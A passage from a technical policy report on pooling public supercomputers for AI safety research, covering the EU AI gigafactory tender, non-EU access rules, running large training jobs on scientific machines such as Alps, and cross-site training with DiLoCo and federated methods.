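| EU money for the opening phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money in total, per site | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, and several can split the cost. In the tender's example, one state pays €120 million and another €80 million towards the same large site. The EU's contribution can't exceed 17% of the consortium's spending on computing equipment.

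If all seven sites open at their minimum size, they will have 220,000 H100-equivalents, about nine times as many as JUPITER. After expansion they would have 600,000, or two-fifths of what Colossus 2 has now. But most of that capacity will serve paying customers. The governments will own none of it and can use only the hours they buy.

The number of those hours depends on the prices that consortia offer. In the opening phase, the EU and the matching states would spend €2 billion over five years. If an hour on one H100 cost €2, they would get a billion GPU-hours, equivalent to about 22,800 chips running continuously for those five years. That would give Europe's public users roughly the capacity of one more JUPITER, spread over seven sites. At €1 an hour, they would get twice as much capacity.

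Only part of the purchase would help a safety team that trains models or studies their internals. The governments are buying services rather than bare chips. At the large sites, about 60% of the time will come as a managed platform where users can develop and train their own models, and about 40% as finished services, such as ready-made models that answer requests. At the medium sites, the split is even. The finished services suit a town hall that wants to translate documents, but they may give a researcher no more access to a model's internals than a company's chat service does.

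Large training runs could also have trouble getting a big enough block of chips. Under the tender, operators would provide one undivided allocation for exceptionally heavy work when the governments request it, but only "on a best-efforts basis". Commercial customers will share the machines, so a team with a deadline would want a firmer written commitment.

The fair-return principle applies more strongly to gigafactories. In guidance written before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU explained that a government's pledge lapses if no site on its territory wins, though the government may choose to support a site abroad. This makes it easy for governments to pledge money, but national funds will mostly support gigafactories at home, and most sharing across borders will come through the EU's half. Countries without a site can still buy time under the joint agreement.

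### A tender that keeps moving

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a deadline of 12 November 2026, which has since moved several times. Winners were to be chosen in early 2027, and sites were to be working within 18 months.

Infobae reported on 22 October that the Commission had extended the bidding deadline to 3 December and, citing unnamed sources, that nobody had yet submitted a bid. A lack of bids weeks before a deadline isn't very telling, since consortia tend to submit complicated bids at the last moment. The official explanation in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) is more informative. On 5 November, the call moved the deadline for medium sites to February so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money.

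Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the delay was very regrettable but that governments had asked for it, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said that several countries and companies have to cooperate on projects worth billions. The Commission had also expected only four or five candidates but received 77 early proposals for 60 locations.

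ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that the deadline for large sites moved again on 25 November, to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* says the extension gives bidders more time to prepare. Portugal is among the governments still keen. It has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain and has just guaranteed its candidate site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes.

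Virkkunen hopes projects can start within a year. If contracts are signed between spring and late 2027 and the winners use the full 18 months, the sites will open between late 2028 and mid-2029.

Some bidders doubt that the plan makes business sense. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report, based on three participants, that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. This is weak evidence about demand, because bidders who hope for better terms have a reason to sound pessimistic. Bidders also complain about the funding, and the tender confirms that only €1 billion of the possible €5 billion from the EU is firm. The rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which governments haven't agreed on.

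The EU announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and nearly two years later nobody has begun to build one. Isambard-AI, which a single government paid for, took 22 months from the choice of site to switch-on. Once a machine exists, Europe can approve a start-up's request for time on it in two days, but getting many governments to pay for a machine takes years. Sharing existing computers would therefore avoid the slowest step.

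### How countries outside the EU got in

PRACE was the most open of these schemes. Academics anywhere in the world could apply for time, but companies needed a base or substantial research in Europe. EuroHPC is stricter and mostly opens its machines to users from countries that have paid into EU programmes.

For the older supercomputers, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, 17 of them outside the EU, including Switzerland, Israel, Tunisia and the UK. Most of the 17 qualify because they were associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Association involved a financial contribution. For machines acquired after 2020, countries outside the EU qualify if they are associated with one of two newer programmes, Horizon Europe or Digital Europe.

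Canada and South Korea have both joined part of Horizon Europe, so this wording, read literally, might make their researchers eligible for time on JUPITER. The Toronto institute should ask EuroHPC before relying on this, because individual calls can add restrictions.

The UK belonged to PRACE but didn't join EuroHPC when other countries founded it, and later left the EU. British researchers kept access to several EuroHPC machines because Horizon 2020 had partly funded them, and the withdrawal agreement preserved British rights under programmes from that period. The UK joined Horizon Europe in January 2024 and EuroHPC that May. It takes part mainly in EuroHPC's research projects, and it didn't have to offer time on Isambard-AI or Dawn in exchange.

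Foreign companies can join the gigafactories more easily than foreign governments can. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reports that firms from the US, the UK, Japan and India may join bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes one such consortium, in which the British cloud company Nscale has joined Nordic and Estonian firms to plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. But every site must be in the EU, and a European-controlled organisation must lead each consortium.

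The tender allows customers from anywhere in the world, subject to screening. If an agreement with a user from outside the EU might raise concerns about security or strategic interests, a public oversight body must approve it in advance. The rule covers the whole site, including capacity that an American cloud company rents and resells. A foreign safety institute could expect scrutiny if it wanted to test models for dangerous skills.

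These arrangements set no precedent for a pool that includes Japan, Canada or the United States as equal partners. Apart from small joint research projects, outsiders have gained access by paying into an EU programme or joining a commercial bid, not by putting hours from their own national machines into a common pool and drawing on Europe's in return. The EU budget also gave European governments a way to resolve their dispute over PRACE's costs, because it could pay for part of the next generation of machines. A wider group of countries would have no such shared budget.

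## Do machines built for scientific simulation suit AI work?

The newer public machines suit AI training well, and engineers have fixed most of the problems early users had. These machines are less suited to work that needs a model to stay running all day, such as testing AI agents. The older simulation machines can also train AI models, but more slowly.

The simplest difference is in arithmetic. A training run leaves a chip's 64-bit circuits idle, but this hardly matters on an H100, which is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. LUMI's MI250X and Leonardo's A100 chips don't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a team that trains partly in 8 bits on a newer machine can't do the same on LUMI or Leonardo.

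How well a machine suits AI work depends on its owner's purpose as well as its age. AIST has built its ABCI machines for AI since 2018. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a 16-bit peak about 15 times the 64-bit peak for both the first ABCI and the current one. Isambard-AI was also designed for AI, while Alps and JUPITER serve climate scientists and AI researchers with the same chips.

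### Training Apertus on Alps

The most detailed record of a large training run on a shared scientific machine comes from Switzerland, where ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained the Apertus models on the Alps supercomputer between March and August 2025. The 70-billion-parameter version used 2,048 to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 GH200 chips. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours.

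The simple formula predicts considerably less:

| Way of counting | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Formula, at 40% utilisation | 4.4 |
| 15 trillion tokens at the measured 723 tokens per second per chip | 5.8 |
| Reported for the main run | about 6 |
| Team's estimate for a realistic run: 90 days on 4,096 chips | 8.8 |

Most of the gap between the first row and the third comes from lower utilisation. At 723 tokens per second, each chip does about 31% of its peak arithmetic, not the 40% the formula assumes. That speed is for 4,096 chips, where the team measured 80% of the per-chip efficiency it got on 32. Utilisation on 32 chips must therefore have been about 38%, so most of the loss came from running on many more chips.

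The reported 6 million GPU-hours exclude model loading, the slow early period, failures and downtime. The 90-day estimate allows for such overheads and is twice what the formula gives. This supports the earlier advice to request double the calculated hours, even for a team with help from a national centre's engineers.

Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) show in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that their early runs on 2,048 chips varied widely in speed and restarted often. Slow storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver software caused most of these problems. After the fixes, the speed was steady apart from short, predictable dips when the program saved its state or cleared unused memory.

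### Traffic between the chips

In many simulations, each chip handles one region of space and exchanges data mainly with the chips that handle neighbouring regions. In AI training, all the groups of chips must combine their corrections to the model before any group can continue. When Apertus was trained on 4,096 chips with 16.8 million tokens per round, this happened about every 5.7 seconds. The chips also exchanged smaller messages throughout each round, because the model was too big to fit on one chip.

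Alps, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0 give each GPU a network link of 200 gigabits a second, compared with 400 in Meta's clusters for Llama 3. This may partly explain why Meta kept utilisation at 38 to 43% on up to 16,000 chips, while Apertus fell to 31% on a quarter as many. In ABCI 3.0, any half of the machine can exchange data with the other half at the links' full speed, so a job shouldn't slow down because the scheduler has spread it across distant servers.

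On Alps, software caused much of the delay. Short control messages waited behind bulk data because the network software had put them in the wrong traffic class. Mismatched versions of two communication programs also made the exchanges unstable. The training program sent many small messages, each with a fixed delay, and the team got better results by merging them into fewer, larger ones.

The standard network software now includes the traffic-class fix, starting with version 2.2 of the libfabric library. Isambard-AI, LUMI and Frontier use the same type of network as Alps, so their users should benefit without repeating the investigation. A shared pool would gain a lot if its centres exchanged fixes like this one, and doing so would cost almost nothing.

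### Many small files

Supercomputers usually store data on a parallel file system, which spreads large files over many disks. This works well when a simulation writes a few huge files. But AI programs often read thousands of small pieces of data in random order, so the few servers that track file names and locations can become a bottleneck. Even a Python installation with the usual AI libraries can contain tens of thousands of files.

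The Apertus team avoided part of this problem by packing its tokenised text into about 2,800 files averaging 22 gigabytes, or 63 terabytes in total. Reading the files from hard disks shared with other scientists still caused trouble, because thousands of processes made small reads at the same time and competed with other users' reads. The required data rate was low. At about four bytes per token, 4,096 chips working at full speed need only 12 megabytes of new text a second, which a home internet connection could supply. Moving the text to flash storage made the speed much steadier.

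Training the 8-billion-parameter model brought some of these problems back. The smaller model processed text faster than the larger one, so it put more load on storage despite using fewer nodes. Safety teams mostly train small models, so they should test their data loading before a long run.

Machines designed for AI have storage better suited to AI work. ABCI 3.0 has 75 petabytes of storage, all of it flash. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues specified about 20 petabytes of flash for Isambard-AI's main file system, which can handle up to 35 million small random reads a second. They argue that a parallel file system alone isn't enough for AI, so they added a second system for sharing data and separating users. Alps relies mostly on 100 petabytes of hard disk, with a few petabytes of flash.

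AI users can also slow the machine for others. Converting the Apertus text to tokens took only about 60 node-hours, but the tests and the final conversion loaded the file system so heavily that other users temporarily had less access. A visiting team should tell the centre before it starts such a job, even if the job needs few node-hours.

### How often do long runs fail?

One broken chip can stop a training job that uses thousands. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, cites evidence that for jobs above 32 GPUs, the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. This makes it possible to compare failure records from clusters of different sizes.

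Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 405B training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) gives failure rates for two other Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, which are in some ways a better comparison for a public machine because many researchers share them.

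| Record | GPU-hours per failure | Average gap on 4,096 GPUs | Average gap on 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-2 | 82,000 | 20 hours | 27 days |
| Llama 3 405B | 51,000 | 12 hours | 16 days |
| RSC-1 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 10 days |
| Apertus on Alps | about 12,000 | about 3 hours | about 4 days |

The Apertus row is a rough estimate. The technical report gives only "a few hours" between failures, so the table uses three hours on 4,096 chips. The other rows all come from Meta, which may count failures differently from CSCS. Still, Alps was probably less reliable than Meta's clusters at the time, by a factor of two or more.

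Some causes are specific to a shared machine or to a new kind of chip. A bug in the Linux kernel often crashed nodes during long runs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. The GH200's CPU and GPU share one memory system, and Linux sometimes filled the GPU's part with copies of recently read files, so training ran out of memory. CSCS began checking that at least 90% of each GPU's memory was free before a job could use the node. Nvidia has since corrected the fault in its driver. Isambard-AI and JUPITER use the same superchip, so keeping the driver up to date is important for their operators.

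Many ordinary faults are quick to repair. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports 21 faults on a Japanese AI cluster. Nine involved GPUs, and restarting a node resolved 10 of the 21. CSCS kept spare nodes ready so that Apertus training could restart without waiting for repairs. Outside events also interrupted the training, including a storm that disabled the centre's lake-water cooling.

### Saving work at the right moment

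A failure destroys all the work since the last checkpoint. Saving too rarely loses work, but saving too often slows the run. A standard approximation, the Young–Daly formula, balances the two:

time between checkpoints ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes 10 seconds and failures come every three hours, the formula gives an interval of √(2 × 10 × 10,800) seconds, or about 8 minutes. The Apertus team used the formula and saved every 250 rounds, which is about 24 minutes at full speed on 4,096 chips. Each checkpoint probably delayed training by more than the few seconds that *Apertus* mentions, because saving in the background still slowed training a little.

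Failures are much rarer in the usual example of a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, and if each checkpoint takes 30 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is about two and a half hours. The run takes five days, so it would probably finish without a hardware failure. Even at the rate for Alps, the team should expect only one or two failures.

Larger runs need much more attention. RSC-1 jobs that used 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs and ran for more than two days spent about 90% of their time on productive training, assuming five minutes for each restart and each checkpoint. At full speed, Apertus would have needed 59 days on 4,096 chips, 65% of the 90 days the team considers realistic. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, but a public centre attempting its first large run should plan for a figure closer to 65% than 90%.

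### Runs that outlast the queue

A 90-day run doesn't fit in a queue that stops every job after 24 hours. CSCS raised the limit to 48 hours for Apertus and set aside a group of nodes for large jobs. At that limit, a 90-day run still takes at least 45 jobs. Once each job was running properly, it submitted the next one. A few minutes before a job's time ran out, the scheduler sent it a signal so that it could save a checkpoint, and the next job continued from there.

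A safety team with a five-day run can use the same method on Isambard-AI without any special limit. The main drawback is waiting between jobs. If each of the four later jobs waits six hours for 32 free nodes, the run takes six days instead of five. Reservations avoid these waits. In their 2024 design, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned to offer reservations with fixed start and end times alongside the ordinary queue. Takano and colleagues also planned to relax ABCI's limits on job size and length.

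More unusually, Alps's software divides the machine into virtual clusters, and staff can move nodes between them without touching the hardware. CSCS gave Apertus extra chips to meet its release date. When other high-priority work took most of the machine, CSCS could also keep a minimum number of nodes for Apertus so that training continued slowly.

Although Apertus was a national flagship project, it had to give up computing capacity to other users, including teams preparing entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award. A foreign safety team competing for nodes would be more likely to lose them than to gain them.

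### Models that have to stay on

A simulation runs and then stops, but a model service must stay ready to answer requests quickly, perhaps for months. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict at CSCS. A service can be run through a batch queue by repeatedly submitting new jobs, but this breaks easily. Keeping a service on permanently wastes expensive chips, which sit idle when nobody is using the model.

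Cloud companies usually manage services with Kubernetes, a program that runs software and restarts it after a fault. CSCS now runs Kubernetes beside Slurm, on about a dozen of Alps's more than 2,500 nodes. Users can build their own services there or send requests to models that the centre keeps available. If each node has four GH200s, the dozen could hold about four copies of Llama 3 405B at 16 bits. That would be enough for a few teams to experiment, but not for large-scale testing.

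Other centres are making similar changes. Lux, the new machine at Oak Ridge, runs both Slurm and Kubernetes. According to heise online's *JUPITER*, Jülich plans to add a third module, JARVIS, to JUPITER as a cloud platform for using trained models. The main GPU module would continue to do the training. Bristol started with Slurm because it was faster to set up, and planned to add Kubernetes later.

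ABCI 3.0 has several cloud features but still uses a batch scheduler. Users can work through a web browser, store data in the format of Amazon's cloud storage, and request one GPU instead of a whole server of eight. These features are convenient for trying out a small model, but they don't let users keep a service running past the job's time limit.

For many safety tests, a team can put the model and the test program in the same job, start both, save the answers and stop. Running a billion test tokens through Llama 3 405B, as in the earlier example, takes about 2,300 GPU-hours. On Isambard-AI, 24 nodes could do it in a day, within one ordinary job.

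Agents are harder to fit into a batch job. They may write and run programs, browse websites and wait for slow tools while the GPUs that hold the model sit idle, and that idle time still counts against the project's budget. Internet access can also be a problem. During the Apertus project, large-scale web crawling from CSCS set off alarms at internet providers because it looked like an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists with no connection to the project would have lost access to outside services. A centre is likely to object if a team wants hundreds of agents to browse freely.

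### Software for Arm and AMD

Apertus is good evidence that Arm processors are a minor obstacle. Its team trained it on the same Arm-based superchip that Isambard-AI uses, starting from Nvidia's ready-made containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs). The serious faults that Coles and colleagues describe were in drivers, memory, storage and networking, not in the Arm instruction set. A newcomer's most likely mistake is to build a container on an x86 laptop, because it won't start on an Arm machine. The standard login nodes in Bristol's design were also x86, so the centre planned to turn some Arm compute nodes into login nodes.

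AMD chips require more changes, because much AI software uses Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. Common tools such as PyTorch also run on AMD's equivalent, ROCm, so an ordinary training program may need few changes. Custom code is harder to adapt. For Apertus, CSCS wrote a CUDA routine for an unusual mathematical function in the model, which made that step about 20% faster. Running such a routine on LUMI's AMD chips would require converting or rewriting it.

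The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, ran the best test of AMD hardware for AI when it trained two copies of its fully open model, OLMo 7B. One copy used up to 1,024 of LUMI's AMD MI250X chips, and the other used Nvidia A100s in a commercial cloud. After 2 trillion tokens, the two performed almost identically in the institute's tests. A safety experiment of similar size should therefore give valid results on LUMI, though the team may need extra weeks to prepare its software.

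Reinforcement learning has the least mature software on any of these machines. In this training, the model produces answers, another program scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Several copies of the model must answer questions while training continues. For Apertus, building one container with all the required programs could take 8 to 10 hours, so each mistake could delay the work by a working day.

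Small faults also grow quickly with scale. One reinforcement learning program assigned network ports at random and sometimes gave two model servers on the same node the same port. The chance of this was about 0.6% at small scale. If that is the chance for each node, the chance of at least one collision on 256 nodes is 1 − 0.994^256, or about 78%, which is what the engineers found. The program also loaded the 150-gigabyte model separately for every GPU, which overwhelmed the file system. CSCS changed it to read the model once and send it to the other GPUs over the network. After more tuning of memory use, training could run for 18 to 24 hours without interruption.

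### What simulation scientists are losing

Simulation scientists have the opposite complaint, that their centres are buying chips designed for AI. Nvidia's H100 reaches 67 teraflops at 64-bit precision, the newer B200 only about 40, and the B300 that followed little more than 1. AMD's MI355X, the chip in Lux, has about half the 64-bit matrix speed of the earlier MI300X. A climate group whose centre replaced its H100s with the same number of B300s would lose over 98% of its peak 64-bit speed.

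Nvidia's answer is to imitate 64-bit arithmetic. Software splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies them on the fast low-precision circuits and combines the results. This can work well for multiplying large matrices, but many simulations do other kinds of arithmetic. However, many simulations spend most of their time waiting for data, and the B200 reads its memory more than twice as fast as the H100, so some of them could run faster on the newer chip despite its lower peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

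Chip makers still make some chips for these users. AMD's MI430X keeps fast 64-bit circuits, and both Discovery in the United States and Alice Recoque in France are due to use it. General-purpose centres can still buy a chip that serves both groups, though it will probably give AI users less speed for the money than a chip made only for them.

The complaint matters for an international pool because safety teams would use the same machines and budgets. Astronomers who already have fewer suitable chips won't want hours to go to foreign AI researchers. Time on Isambard-AI or ABCI should be easier to pledge, since those machines were built for AI and simulation users have a weaker claim to them.

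### Which safety work fits?

These machines are best suited to training small models to compare two versions of a dataset, as in the studies of filtered or poisoned training text. Such experiments need a block of connected chips for a few days, can stop and restart, and are too small to have many failures. Testing a finished model with a fixed list of questions also suits these machines.

Further training of an existing model is nearly as easy. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5,500 tokens per second per GPU on 256 nodes, a speed that only the smaller Apertus model could reach. At that rate, training that model on its extra 4 trillion tokens would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, or eight days on 1,024 GPUs. A safety team would rarely need so many tokens. The Apertus developers also publish intermediate checkpoints and the training data, so researchers can study when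 a behaviour appeared without repeating the training.

Before releasing version 1.5, its developers made copies of each candidate model, removed the copies' tendency to refuse requests, and tested what dangerous help the copies could give. Making and questioning such copies takes little computing and suits a batch queue.

Research on a model's internals can run into storage limits. Llama 3 405B produces 16,384 numbers per token at each of its 126 layers. Saving all of them at 16 bits each for a billion tokens would take about 4 petabytes, a sixth of Isambard-AI's storage. Saving just one layer would take 33 terabytes, which is manageable. A team that needs every layer should analyse the numbers as the model produces them and save only the results.

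Large reinforcement learning experiments and long tests of agents suit these machines worst, but safety researchers need such experiments to understand how agents behave over long tasks. If the pool offered only batch time, researchers would have to do this work on rented clouds. Even a few dozen nodes managed by Kubernetes, with staff who know the software, would make the pool useful for smaller studies of agents.

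## Can several supercomputers train one model together?

Several supercomputers can train one model together, at least if the model is small. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee, which are up to 7,400 km apart. The model was noticeably worse than one they trained on Snellius alone. A simpler run on just Snellius and LUMI took more than three times as long as a run on Snellius alone.

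Much of that gap is probably avoidable, because Google researchers have trained larger models in separated groups of chips with almost no loss of quality. Queues, mismatched chips and firewalls at public centres will be harder to remove. Most safety teams can avoid these problems, because their work divides into separate jobs that exchange no data.

### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

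In ordinary training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model. Each group computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter, and the groups must average their gradients after every step to keep the copies identical.

For 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the list takes up 140 gigabytes. A link of 100 gigabits a second carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so sending the list one way takes about 11 seconds. If each site sends its list to a central server and then fetches the average, the exchange takes about 22 seconds.

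A training step is much shorter than that, about 5.7 seconds for the larger Apertus model on 4,096 chips. Suppose two sites with about 2,000 chips each split this work and need 6 seconds a step. If they exchange gradients after every step, their chips compute for 6 seconds and then wait for 22 seconds. Exchanging only once every 100 steps lets the chips compute for 10 minutes before the same 22-second wait.

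| Link speed (gigabits a second) | Time for one exchange | Time spent computing: exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 seconds | 21% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 | 3.7 minutes | 3% | 73% | 93% |
| 1 | 37 minutes | 0.3% | 21% | 57% |

These figures are for a job whose chips stop during an exchange and that has the link to itself. Better software can let the chips keep working during an exchange, but on a research network other users will usually want part of the link.

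### DiLoCo, step by step

Sites can't simply skip 99 exchanges out of 100, because their copies of the model would drift apart and the gradients would no longer refer to the same parameters. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way around this. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and each round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the shared model, w, to every site.
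2. Each site trains its copy on its own part of the text for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Site i ends up with parameters θᵢ and sends the server the change, dᵢ = θᵢ − w.
4. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts the next round.

The server doesn't just adopt the average. It uses an "outer optimiser", which treats the average change as a suggestion about where to go next:

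v_new = w + η × (average of the dᵢ)

w_new = v_new + β × (v_new − v_old)

The outer learning rate, η, sets how much of the average change the server applies. The momentum, β, sets how much of v_old, the value of v from the previous round, carries forward. Douillard and colleagues got good results with η = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Setting η to 1 and β to 0 gives plain averaging, an older method that did poorly in their tests.

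Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00. In the first round, one site moves it to 1.10 and another to 1.06, so the average change is 0.08. Then v_new is 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 1.056. Since v_old is the starting value of 1.00, w_new is 1.056 + 0.9 × 0.056, or about 1.106. The server therefore moves the parameter slightly further than either site did. If one site had moved it up by 0.10 and the other down by 0.10, the server would have left it at 1.00.

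Within a site, training works as usual, so the site's chips still need fast links to each other. Each site must also have enough chips to hold the whole model, so two small machines can't use DiLoCo to train a model that is too big for either of them.

### How good are the resulting models?

Researchers usually compare language models by their loss or their perplexity, and lower is better for both. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and perplexity is calculated from the loss in a way that exaggerates differences.

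In the main 2023 test, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters and exchanged changes every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computing, data and number of steps. Ordinary training in eight times as many smaller steps reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

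Those models were tiny. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested sizes up to 10 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps. This table gives DiLoCo's loss compared with ordinary training:

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
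| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty shrinks as the models grow and disappears with two copies. The negative figures need some care because DiLoCo's outer optimiser also helps when there is only one copy and nothing to exchange. At 10 billion parameters, it lowered that copy's loss by the same 0.2%. Compared with the single copy, splitting the work in two did not raise the loss, and splitting it in four raised it by about 0.5%. A pool of two or three large sites is therefore a much better prospect than a pool of eight small ones.

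Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth such training would need between sites. For Llama 3 405B, ordinary training needs about 324 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo needs about 34 if the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, or 13 if they do so every 300.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to reduce the traffic further. The sites send a few layers of the model at a time, to avoid one huge burst of data, and keep training while the data travels. They also round each change to 4 bits, which would shrink the 140 gigabytes in the earlier example to 35. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way on 250 billion tokens had the same loss as one trained the ordinary way, 2.45, after exchanging 400 times less data. By the paper's estimate, the training would take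 under 9 hours over a link of 1 gigabit a second, compared with 46 days for the ordinary method.

### Larger runs outside public centres

INTELLECT-1, the first DiLoCo run at 10 billion parameters, used machines around the world and ended in 2024 after training on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about three times the computing for the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a successor with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join without permission. The model scored about as well as models of similar size trained in single data centres. However, the models differed in their training text and methods, so the comparison can't show exactly how much distance affected the scores.

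Google's results are better controlled. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 64.1% for a newer version of the method and 64.4% for ordinary training in tests with Google's Gemma 4 models. Douillard's team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods.

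NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart. Its software splits the data exchanged between the sites into chunks and sends them while the chips compute.

The companies chose the chips and software at every site in their runs. Public centres can't offer that choice, so experiments on government machines are a better guide to what a pool of public supercomputers could do.

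### Three experiments on government machines

The US Department of Energy describes the first of these experiments as the earliest of its kind on its largest supercomputers (DOE, 2025). In *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing model, Llama 2 7B, on chemistry questions. They used almost 1,800 GPUs from three manufacturers, across 64 nodes each on Aurora, Frontier and Perlmutter and 63 on Polaris, where one node had failed.

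Each machine trained on a different kind of question for about 40 minutes, and then a server in Illinois averaged the four models. Over eight rounds, the joint model's loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, which was lower than the loss of any single machine's model. However, the joint model had an advantage because each machine's model had trained only on its own questions. The experiment shows that the method works on these machines, but it doesn't show how the method compares with training on all the questions at one site.

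*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second experiment, which used larger models. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories jointly trained Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers. The laboratories have since used the same system on machines including El Capitan, with private data that can't leave the laboratory that holds it, so joining sites was the only way to use all the data.

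Palanciyan and colleagues ran the third experiment, the only one of the three that crossed a border or trained a model from scratch. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the three-site run used just 12 GPUs, the equivalent of one node at each site.

| Training of the 0.6-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Snellius alone | 28.2 | 5 h 41 min |
| Snellius and LUMI | 37.5 | 19 h 48 min |
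| Snellius, LUMI and Frontier | 34.7 | about a day |

The two-site model's loss was about 8.5% higher than that of the model trained on Snellius. Charles and colleagues found a penalty of 0.2% for a model of nearly the same size, but they tuned the learning rates for each method. The settings in the European experiment were far from ideal even for ordinary training, since a higher learning rate alone cut the Snellius model's perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5. The European team also exchanged changes every 100 steps instead of every 30, but Google's tests suggest that this matters little. Poor tuning is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the gap, although nobody has yet repeated the run with better settings to confirm it.

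The three-site result isn't evidence that a third machine helps either, because LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway through and Snellius finished the training by itself.

### Getting several machines at the same time

A DiLoCo round ends only when every site has sent its results, so in the simplest version all the machines must run at the same time. Li and colleagues negotiated at length with the operators to reserve all four machines for the same hours, a process they say "does not scale".

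Without advance reservations, the team would have depended on four separate queues. Jobs of 64 nodes or more on Polaris have waited a median of over 100 hours. Frontier stops Palanciyan and colleagues' jobs after 24 hours, so a job there could run out of time before its partner job on another machine started.

One solution is to let machines join and leave during training. In the system that Palanciyan and colleagues built, training continues with whichever sites are running. A machine that joins late fetches the current model, and the server rejects changes based on an outdated one. A coordinator assigns each site a few blocks of text at a time. If a site drops out, the coordinator reassigns its unfinished blocks to another. In a 23.8-hour run, sites dropped out four times. The coordinator took back 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had assigned, and no block was lost or used twice.

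Their software also estimates when each machine will be free. It asks the scheduler when an imaginary job would start, without submitting one, and then plans which sites to use. The team projected how this would work for a 100-billion-token run on Snellius and LUMI, assuming that neither machine ever waits for the other:

| State of the queues | What the planner does | Days, with the planner | Days, if both must start together |
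|---|---|---|---|
| Both free | Uses both | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Snellius busy for 40 hours | Starts on LUMI, adds Snellius later | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| LUMI busy for 40 hours | Uses Snellius only | 1.6 | 2.8 |

In the last case, Snellius finishes the job before LUMI becomes available, so the best plan is to use Snellius alone.

A newer method, FedQueue, also accounts for queue delays when it combines the sites' changes. Kotevska and colleagues report that it reached its target accuracy 60% faster than four existing methods.

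### The slowest machine sets the pace

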